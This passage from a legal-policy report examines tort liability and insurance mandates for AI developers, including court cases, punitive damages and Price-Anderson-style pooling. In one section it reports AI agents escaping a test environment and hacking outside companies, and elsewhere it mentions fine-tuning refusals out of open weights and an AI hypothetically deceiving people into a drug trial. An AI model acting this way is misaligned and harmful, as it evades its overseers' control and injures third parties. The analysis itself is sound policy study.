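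This rule could exclude most of the losses in a large cyberattack from liability. An attack that froze a payment system for a week might cost billions of dollars without injuring anyone or damaging property, and most of the businesses that lost money would have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to financial loss when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. This would help more when an AI agent carries out a theft itself than when it only advises a human thief.

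### Product liability and abnormally dangerous activities

Product liability looks easier for plaintiffs, but they must first persuade a court that a model is a product. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled the question.

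The family would also have to prove that the product was defective. Many courts ask whether a reasonable, safer design was available, which is close to the negligence test. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. In the hospital case, the model found a flaw and wrote working code, which is what customers want from a programming model, so the family would have to argue that the filters were defective. The developer would answer that the criminal had defeated a safety device. That defense might fail, because manufacturers generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse.

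Product liability also applies only when a company sells or distributes something. It would probably not cover a model that a developer used only internally or one that thieves copied from its servers, and Ramakrishnan regards both as serious gaps. Negligence covers both cases because it applies to any conduct.

The third route, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, would not require plaintiffs to prove carelessness or a defect. In an essay for Noema, Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI development like "housing wild animals or blasting dynamite". Under the usual test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and serious risk of physical harm to people "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors".

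That wording fits the hospital case poorly, because the criminal is one of the actors and he wasn't exercising reasonable care. Courts have refused to apply this kind of strict liability to gun sellers for a similar reason: the danger comes from how somebody uses the gun. The requirement that the activity be uncommon will also become harder to meet as more companies release models with strong hacking abilities.

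Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how strict liability would change developers' behaviour. Weil argues that negligence liability only pushes companies to adopt established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Strict liability would make a company pay for every accident, which would give it a reason to look for new precautions. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer collects only part of the benefit its model brings to other people. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might refuse a useful request for code because a few users would misuse the answer. Weil would have the government subsidise the benefits, but a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about that request.

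Ramakrishnan's position is stronger when the danger is misuse, because the same ability produces both the benefit and the harm. Weil's is stronger when a model escapes its developer's control, because the escape has no comparable benefit and can happen even when everyone involved is careful.

### The same attack with published weights

Now suppose the developer had published the weights. A stranger fine-tunes them to remove the model's refusals and posts the modified version under a false name. The criminal downloads it and runs the attack on a rented server.

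The developer could not have refused the criminal's requests or closed his account, so the family has to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless. Removing safeguards from open-weight models is common enough that a developer should expect it. Ramakrishnan doubts that a developer should pay when, for example, a respectable university licenses the developer's weights and then fine-tunes them badly. His reasoning depends on the developer having no cause to suspect carelessness, but a developer that releases its weights to the public can't vouch for the people who use them.

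Breach would be harder to prove for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The jury would have to weigh the danger against the benefits of publication, which include independent safety research, more competition and better tools for people defending computer networks. Ramakrishnan thinks it may be right to publish a model with strong hacking abilities if defenders gain more than attackers. A developer could also show that it had tested the model before release by trying to fine-tune it for malicious purposes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

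Proving causation might be impossible. The developer has no record of what the criminal asked, and investigators may never learn which model the criminal used. Even if they do, the developer can name other open models, including foreign ones, that would have worked as well. In a product liability case, it could also argue that someone else substantially changed the product after release, which is often a defence.

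The person who removed the safeguards is a better defendant in principle, because he did so deliberately, but he is anonymous and probably has little money. A foreign developer may be wealthy but have no assets that an American court can reach. Weil wants a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil says that Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. But he says no court would make Meta pay for an accident at OpenAI if Chinese laboratories had learned from Meta's model and OpenAI had become less careful while trying to stay ahead of them. For that reason, although he wants liability at the centre of AI policy, he thinks open release may need direct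 regulation.

### Attacks that no criminal ordered

Tort law works better against a developer when nobody else chose to do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Techdirt. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three companies during security tests.

If agents like these had taken down the hospital network, the developer could not have blamed a criminal. It had chosen the task and the test environment, and it held the records. A California law, Assembly Bill 316, also bars the defense that the AI acted autonomously. The family would still have to prove carelessness unless a court applied strict liability.

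Federal hacking law may offer less help. Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled, in a case about an AI agent, that a person and not the agent does the "accessing" under the statute. Courts still have to decide which person that is. The statute also requires intent, which a company can deny if its agent broke into a system by mistake.

Four advocacy groups are trying to stop such attacks without claiming damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in San Francisco in November, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unlawful or unfair business practices. The groups cite reports that the companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events, but their allegations are unproved. They want an injunction, a court order that could make the companies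 change how they operate before a worse incident occurs. California law requires private plaintiffs in such cases to have lost money or property themselves, which advocacy groups may find hard to show.

### When damages punish speech

The First Amendment can limit tort liability because courts treat an award of damages as government action. This is so even though tort law looks safer than requiring a licence to release a model, since damages come after the event. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury awarded a city commissioner $500,000 over errors in a newspaper advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a state restricts speech when its courts make a speaker pay for it. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Court held that the First Amendment protected a church from paying damages to the father of a dead Marine whose funeral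 its members had picketed.

Even inaccurate instructions can have protection. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher wasn't liable, because product liability doesn't apply to the ideas in a book and publishers have no duty to check their authors' facts. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product.

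The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997). A murderer had closely followed a manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued its publisher. The court let the case proceed because the First Amendment does not protect someone who knowingly helps with a crime. For the purposes of that ruling, the publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals.

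A developer facing the hospital suit would compare its model to the mushroom book. The family would compare it to the charts, because the criminal wanted code to run on the hospital's computers, not text to read. The chart comparison seems better for a program that carries out an attack. It is less convincing for a written explanation of how ransomware works, which resembles many published books on computer security.

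*Rice* helps the family less than it seems to, because frontier developers forbid hacking and build filters to prevent it, so a plaintiff could seldom show that they meant to help hackers. If courts required intent whenever a model's output counted as speech, an ordinary negligence claim about that output would fail. A company that advertised an unfiltered model to criminals would be much more exposed to liability.

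Plaintiffs can partly avoid the speech defence by suing over conduct, such as poor security or a failure to suspend an account after repeated warnings. The defence would be much harder to avoid if the developer had published the model's weights, because the alleged cause of the harm would be the publication itself.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

The main rulings so far come from suits over suicides and violence, and the most important is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others proceed. According to the Daily Journal, she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. Futurism reported that the defendants had not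 adequately explained to her why words assembled by a language model count as speech.

The judge also allowed product liability claims over the app's design, though not over ideas expressed in it. Her early ruling left the First Amendment question open and let Character.AI raise its users' right to receive speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, a group that litigates such cases, overstated the ruling when it announced that the First Amendment does not apply. No appeals court reviewed her reasoning, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four others.

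*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so very few produce a precedent. A developer can therefore pay many victims without anyone learning what reasonable care requires.

OpenAI faces a similar suit from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in the spring of 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued that August (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Their *First Amended Complaint* claims both product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. OpenAI blamed Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT and noted that its terms forbid using it for self-harm (Lawler, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, 2025).

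Another group of cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause one of these suits while a related state case went ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI is liable. The California courts have combined the state case with a dozen others against the company, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported.

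The Florida State University case is closer to the hospital attack, because the gunman deliberately harmed other people. A widow suing OpenAI over the shooting argued in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not excuse the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A decision on OpenAI's request to dismiss her suit could address speech, foreseeability and the duty to warn.

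Judges can also act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account, and the order protected one woman from one user. An order suspending a whole model would go much further.

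On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. The suits could be expensive for OpenAI, but harm to young users is a different problem from catastrophic risk.

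### Section 230

OpenAI has also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in the Raine case. This 1996 federal law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a social network, for example, when a user posts a libel.

The Section 230 defence fits chatbots poorly because the model composes the answer. During the Supreme Court's argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect content that AI generates. His remark has no legal force, but it follows the statute's wording. A developer would have a somewhat better argument if a user had supplied most of the harmful text and the model had only translated or corrected it.

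Even companies that host other people's posts have been losing on the Section 230 defence when plaintiffs challenge the design of their services. In November 2025 a California judge rejected the defence in suits over social media's effects on young people and sent three of the suits to trial (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025). In February 2026 another California judge tentatively ruled that the state could sue TikTok over allegedly addictive features (Bloomberg Law, *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026).

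Section 230 could matter more for open weights. A website that hosts a file uploaded by someone else is close to the kind of service Congress meant to protect. The family in the hospital case might therefore be able to sue the developer of the original weights, but not the site where the criminal downloaded the modified version.

### Making a small accident pay for a large risk

Even if plaintiffs could win all of these arguments, damages would not adequately deter the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe and a functioning court might not exist afterwards. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for that risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases. Punitive damages go beyond compensation to punish the defendant and deter others.

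A hypothetical release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $100,000 for the accident and $1 million for the catastrophe. Under ordinary damages, the developer would pay only for the accident, so it would ignore about 91% of the expected harm. Because the accident would lead to a lawsuit only once in every thousand such releases, the court would have to award $1 billion in punitive damages each time, ten times the compensation, to charge the developer for the other $1 million.

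The amount depends heavily on how likely the jury thinks the catastrophe was.

| Chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe | Expected loss from it | Punitive damages needed in the accident case | Multiple of the $100 million compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 | $100 million | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $1 billion | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $10 billion | 100 |

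Experts could easily disagree by more than the range in this table. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury will know more than a regulator did before release because it has seen how the system failed. This is a fair point about regulators, but they can correct a bad estimate later, whereas one jury's guess could change what a single company owes by billions of dollars.

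In Weil's example, an AI system deceives people into joining a risky drug trial, and 100 participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, but they may still be too low. They cover the full expected loss only if the accident and a successful lawsuit were certain to happen. If the chance of both happening was 1 in 10, the punitive damages would have to be $20 billion.

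Existing law makes large punitive awards very difficult to obtain. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, so a merely careless developer wouldn't owe them. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensation. The Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and that when compensation is already large, an equal amount may be the limit. A $1 billion punitive award on top of $100 million in compensation would probably be far too large.

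*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be an even greater obstacle. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not part of the case. The Court said that potential harm can count in judging the size of an award, but only potential harm to the plaintiff. Almost all of Weil's trillion dollars would fall on people outside the case, who have not yet suffered any harm.

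His supporters can cite some precedent. *Williams* lets jurors consider danger to others when deciding how blameworthy the defendant was. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that case involved deliberate bad faith and only $19,000 in compensation, so it only weakly supports a $1 billion award against a careless developer. Courts also compare punitive awards with the civil penalties for similar conduct, and SB 53 caps those at $1 million per violation.

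Weil would prefer legislation. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness and set the rules in advance, but it could not override the constitutional limits. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also raises the due process problem, and adds that punitive damages would give developers a confusing signal about which risks to reduce. It favours risk-based fees. In the example above, a fee of $1 million per release would charge the developer the same expected amount before any accident happened.

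The proposal also depends on small accidents giving warning of large ones. Weil concedes that it works badly if developers expect no such warnings. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. In an economic model by Chen et al., which partly supports Weil, making companies pay more than the harm they cause can improve welfare when AI carries extreme risks. But when companies can direct research specifically at those risks, liability can't produce the best result, and regulation may do better.

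### Bills to expand, limit or override liability

California has already barred the autonomy defence and passed Senate Bill 243, which lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Ramakrishnan lists several other proposals. The federal AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability, which would settle much of the argument over whether a model is a product. A Michigan bill would allow punitive damages for children harmed by companion chatbots, and a Florida bill proposed up to $10,000 per violation. Most of these measures respond to suicides and other harm to chatbot users, and none adopts Weil's charge for catastrophic risk.

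Others want to limit liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a broader liability shield, under which developers that met the standards of a licensed private body would not be liable in tort when customers misused their models. In the hospital case, the family would have no claim against a certified developer, so their protection would depend entirely on how good the standards were. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would instead make developers strictly liable for defined catastrophes, up to a cap, and protect everyone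 else in the supply chain from suit. The family would not have to prove carelessness, but the developer would have no legal reason to worry about losses above the cap.

Congress could also override state tort law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Cato Institute, it would ban state laws about AI development for three years but leave most laws about AI's uses in place. The draft has no legal force, but such a ban could affect the three kinds of claim differently. Suits over careless training or poor security for weights seem to concern development, while a suit over a chatbot's conversation with a teenager seems to concern use.

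Whether a federal law overriding state AI statutes would also block tort suits would depend largely on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on differing state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked certain tort suits, because a jury's verdict can impose a requirement. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a ban on differing state boat-safety "laws or regulations" did not block such suits. If Congress wanted to replace state AI statutes but keep state damages claims, it could avoid the dispute by expressly preserving those claims in the law.

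## Can insurance requirements supply the missing money and scrutiny?

Even if the family in the hospital case wins every argument, it can collect only what the developer can pay. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it may cause. In the model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), such a company treats any loss larger than its assets as if it were equal to them. It therefore takes too little care, and it has little reason to insure against the part of a loss that it would never have paid.

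Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its model could cause a $1 trillion loss. A $20 million precaution would cut the chance of that loss by 1 in 10,000, saving society $100 million on average. But the developer can lose no more than $50 billion, so the precaution would save it only $5 million on average, and the developer doesn't take it.

A law requiring the developer to carry $10 billion of insurance would change this very little. Together, the developer and its insurer would have $60 billion at stake, so the precaution would be worth $6 million to them. The insurer's share of that is $1 million, so it would do better to raise the premium by that amount than to insist on a precaution that costs its customer $20 million.

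The same law could make the developer less careful about smaller accidents, a problem called moral hazard. Without insurance, the developer would pay for a $5 billion accident itself, but with $10 billion of cover at a fixed premium, the insurer would pay for all of it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a customer is, and to reduce it when they can't.

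A mandate is therefore useful mainly if insurers inspect developers, charge the careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. An inspector might find overlooked precautions that cost less than $6 million, or precautions that also prevent ordinary accidents.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides that kind of scrutiny. An insurer could require access to test results and incident records in its contract, and it would not need a warrant because the developer had agreed. But if a statute dictated the inspections, a court might treat the inspector as an agent of the government.

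### What insurers have done in other industries

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began in 1866, when boilers often exploded. It sent engineers to examine its customers' boilers, and these inspections were a large part of what customers paid for. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists studied insurers' files of settled malpractice claims to learn how patients had been harmed, and their findings helped them argue for closer monitoring of patients' breathing and oxygen.

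Cyber insurance has a weaker record. Insurers competed for customers on price and often relied on questionnaires. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many began to demand basic protections, such as a second login step. Insurers have also sent customers to lawyers after data breaches, and those lawyers often advise against writing down what went wrong because a plaintiff might obtain the document. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew on this history in a 2025 paper on the limits of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance.

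*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes some insurers that have enforced private safety codes, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation. It also describes others that have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to comply only superficially. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could profit from mandatory insurance, but he does not claim that insurance always makes companies safer.

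Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers punish a company whose product fails them but may not notice a danger to strangers. He agrees that insurance would do little about the judgment-proof problem at the largest developers, whose assets are far larger than any policy they could buy. He bases his case on other reasons why developers take too little care. They are racing for market share, many have overconfident founders, and their rivals share the benefit of any safety research they pay for.

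Insurers learn from claims. They had many boiler explosions and anaesthesia accidents to study, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that worries legislators. An insurer would have to rely on tests and models of how an accident might happen, and a new AI system could make last year's estimate useless.

### What developers can buy

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered harm it caused. Insurers call this "silent AI". The law firm Fenwick says some insurers are now adding explicit AI cover while others exclude AI, which can leave a claim covered by neither of two policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked state regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude harm from AI tools,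 according to *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*.

Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers' interest in such exclusions was still growing in August 2026. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new wording covers. Policyholders will win some of these disputes, because courts usually read an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it.

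Insurance coverage for catastrophes was a problem even before the new exclusions. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could fall under two of these exclusions.

Specialist insurers are entering the market, but they mostly serve businesses that use AI. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that plans to monitor a customer's AI agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. An insurance mandate would need this kind of close supervision, but Harbor had just raised $10 million, which would cover little of the losses from a catastrophe. Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes four government interventions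 to strengthen the market. He wants to speed up the adoption of AI, which might require different policies from a law meant to slow a dangerous release.

Frontier developers have been able to buy very little cover for their size. In October, Insurance Journal (2025) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. One person said the figure was much too high, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of possible claims. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as a catastrophe under SB 53.

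OpenAI was also considering self-insurance, drawing on about $60 billion from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Self-insurance can set money aside for victims, but it doesn't bring in an outsider to check the company's work. Anthropic used its own money towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

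Anthropic made that filing in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. It said that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*) and that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have good legal reasons to list every risk in such a document, but this warning is consistent with what insurers have been willing to sell.

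Trout puts the practical limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion, spread over several policies. In 2025, he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much, but that most AI start-ups would go bankrupt. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if investors put in more money. His figures are now out of date, as he put Anthropic's yearly revenue at about $2 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while reporting a net loss of $80.7 billion.

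### How the nuclear industry insures itself

Most proposals for catastrophic AI insurance borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed to encourage private investment in nuclear power by capping a plant owner's liability for an accident. Congress has since extended the Act through 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

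The system pays for an accident at a large commercial reactor in layers:

1. **Private insurance.** The owner buys $500 million of cover for harm to the public outside the plant. The Act, in the text reproduced by OpenJurist, ties this layer to the maximum that private insurers will sell.
2. **Payments from every reactor.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, that makes $15 billion.
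3. **Congress.** Above that total, owners owe nothing more. The Act commits Congress to reviewing the accident and taking whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public.

The first two layers total $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, puts the total at more than $16 billion in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The difference probably comes from a 5% surcharge that the Act allows for claims and legal costs.

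Most of this money would arrive only after an accident. Owners would then pay the second layer, but the rules limit each reactor's contribution to about $25 million a year, so it would take more than six years to collect the full amount. The third layer is a promise by Congress to legislate. Congress originally offered a federal indemnity of $500 million on top of private insurance, but the owners' contributions have since replaced it for large reactors.

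The shared second layer gives each owner a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams visit plants and grade them. A mutual insurer, owned by the utilities it covers, requires them to belong to the institute and has used the institute's grades to help set premiums.

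This is the best evidence for using insurance to supervise a dangerous industry, but insurers had help from the NRC, which can refuse a licence, send inspectors and shut down a reactor. An AI insurer working under today's state laws would have no regulator with such powers to support it.

### Proposals for AI

Kierans and colleagues treat civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, because an accident in either industry could cause more harm than ordinary compensation can cover. They admit that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the more practical problem of how to define an "AI incident" that triggers payment. A radiation leak is easy to attribute to a particular reactor, but after a cyberattack the parties might argue for years over whether the model contributed.

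Trout has developed the nuclear model furthest. He would add compulsory insurance to the capped strict liability he proposed in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. His 2025 article compares two kinds of mandate. He considers a broad, shallow mandate, which would require many AI companies to carry modest cover against all sorts of accidents, the worse of the two, because he argues that insurers already cover most small accidents and companies have enough reason to prevent them.

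The better kind of mandate would apply to a few major developers and cover only the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage them to form a single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual, so that no developer could avoid hard questions by switching insurers. The mandate would also ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a company that uses one is insuring itself.

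*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) describes how a mutual insurer would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. Lawsuits that settle seldom include an expert investigation into the cause of an accident, but members who had to help pay for the accident would want one.

Frontier developers are less suited to this kind of institute than electric utilities. Many utilities had regional monopolies when they set up theirs, so they could share an embarrassing report without losing customers to the other utilities that read it. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and guard their training methods. Antitrust law also limits what competitors may agree on, and a joint decision to delay a model would be legally risky without protection from Congress.

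The pool would also have few members. To raise $15 billion from six developers after an accident, the mutual would need $2.5 billion from each, about 16 times the contribution for a reactor. The company that caused the accident might be bankrupt by then, and a widely shared flaw could cause accidents at several developers at once.

### The effect of a liability cap

Critics of Price-Anderson object that its liability cap subsidises risk, since the public bears any loss above it. The size of the subsidy is uncertain because it depends on the chance of an extreme accident. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at nearly $22 million a year per reactor in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

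For AI, the effect depends on how rich the developer is. The table again uses the $20 million precaution, which is worth $100 million to society, and assumes a $16 billion cap.

| Arrangement | Most that the developer and its insurers can lose | Value of the precaution to them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with $50 billion, no insurance or cap | $50 billion | $5 million |
| Same developer with $10 billion of insurance | $60 billion | $6 million |
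| Same developer, fully insured up to the cap | $16 billion | $1.6 million |
| Start-up with $1 billion, no insurance or cap | $1 billion | $100,000 |
| Same start-up, fully insured up to the cap | $16 billion | $1.6 million |

The cap reduces the rich developer's incentive to take care by about two-thirds. Insurance up to the same cap makes the start-up's incentive 16 times as large, provided that the insurer notices the precaution and lowers the premium. A legislature could preserve the rich developer's incentive by requiring insurance without capping liability. But developers would then have less reason to support the law, and a liability cap was what drew private companies into nuclear power.

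Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government charge developers a risk-based fee for the risk above the cap. If the fee fell by as much as the precaution reduced the expected loss above $16 billion, the developer would save $98.4 million and would willingly spend $20 million on the precaution.

The developer's decision then depends on the government's estimate of the risk. If officials estimated that the precaution reduced the risk by 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the saving would fall to under $1 million and the developer would skip it. Developers would lobby for low estimates, and a wrong estimate would be hard to detect because the event may never happen.

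### Who may require the insurance

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves insurance regulation mainly to the states. Under the Act, a federal statute overrides a state's insurance law only if it specifically concerns insurance. Congress can still create a national insurance scheme if it says so clearly, as it did for nuclear power.

States could require AI developers to buy insurance, just as they require drivers to insure their cars. New York has a head start because its new AI office sits in the department that regulates insurers, though the RAISE Act doesn't let that office require insurance. If Congress later overrode state AI laws, the McCarran-Ferguson Act might not protect such a mandate. Courts ask whether a state law governs the relationship between insurers and policyholders, and a duty to buy insurance mainly governs the developer. State rules on what an AI insurance policy must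 contain would be more likely to survive.

States can also influence the exclusions, since insurers often need state approval for policy wording. But an insurer that dislikes a regulator's terms can stop selling that kind of policy. State law also limits what a policy may pay for. California does not allow insurance for punitive damages, so compulsory cover there could not fund the large punitive awards that Weil proposes.

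### Insurance as a condition on speech

An insurance requirement raises little First Amendment difficulty if it applies to large AI companies generally and covers harm from poor security or reckless testing. The First Amendment objection is stronger if a developer must show proof of insurance before releasing a model, particularly if the release consists of publishing a file.

In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia county's parade permit ordinance by five votes to four. The ordinance let the county charge up to $1,000 a day for a permit and adjust the fee to the expected cost of keeping order. The county's administrator had no standards to follow in setting the fee, and the cost of policing depended on how angry the speakers' message would make other people.

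An insurer that priced a model's release would also be estimating how other people would react to it. If the premium rose because the model discussed politics bluntly, it would closely resemble the fee in *Forsyth County*. A premium based on whether the model can write working attack code would be easier to defend, because it depends on what the software does. The lack of standards is harder to fix, because private insurers can refuse customers for almost any reason, and under a mandate their refusal would stop the release. Legislators could create an insurer of last resort with published criteria, as many states do for drivers whom nobody else will cover.

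The amount of insurance required also matters. In *Collin v. Smith* (1978), an Illinois village had required a Nazi group to buy $350,000 of insurance before it could march. The group could not find an insurer, and the federal courts blocked the requirement. A law that demanded $10 billion of cover before publication would face the same objection, since OpenAI reportedly struggled to get more than $300 million. Letting developers prove that they can pay from their own assets would make the rule easier for Google to meet, but not for a university.

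By contrast, *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) supports a carefully drafted insurance mandate. The Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large park events because it ignored the content of speech and gave officials adequate standards. Requiring a fixed amount of coverage for every model above a technical threshold would be closer to that system than to the fee in *Forsyth County*. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) limits officials' power to press insurers to punish a customer's speech.

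San José, California, provides the nearest modern test of compulsory insurance for a constitutionally protected activity. Since January 2023, the city has required gun owners to have a homeowner's, renter's or gun policy that covers accidental shootings. It also adopted an annual fee, estimated at $25 a household, to fund a non-profit group that works to reduce gun harm, according to Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Judge Boots Challenge To San Jose Gun Insurance Edict*. Gun owners argued that the law violated the Second Amendment and that making them fund the group violated the First.

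Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to suspend San Jose's gun insurance ordinance in *National Association for Gun Rights v. City of San Jose* (2022), comparing it to nineteenth-century laws that made some gun carriers post a bond. PIA Western Alliance's *San Jose, California's Gun Insurance Law Upheld* (2023) reported that she dismissed many of the association's claims in July 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Challenge to San Jose Gun Liability Insurance Law Axed on Appeal* (2024) reported that the Ninth Circuit then rejected a taxpayer group's separate challenge without deciding whether the law was valid, because the group had not alleged that the city was going to enforce it.

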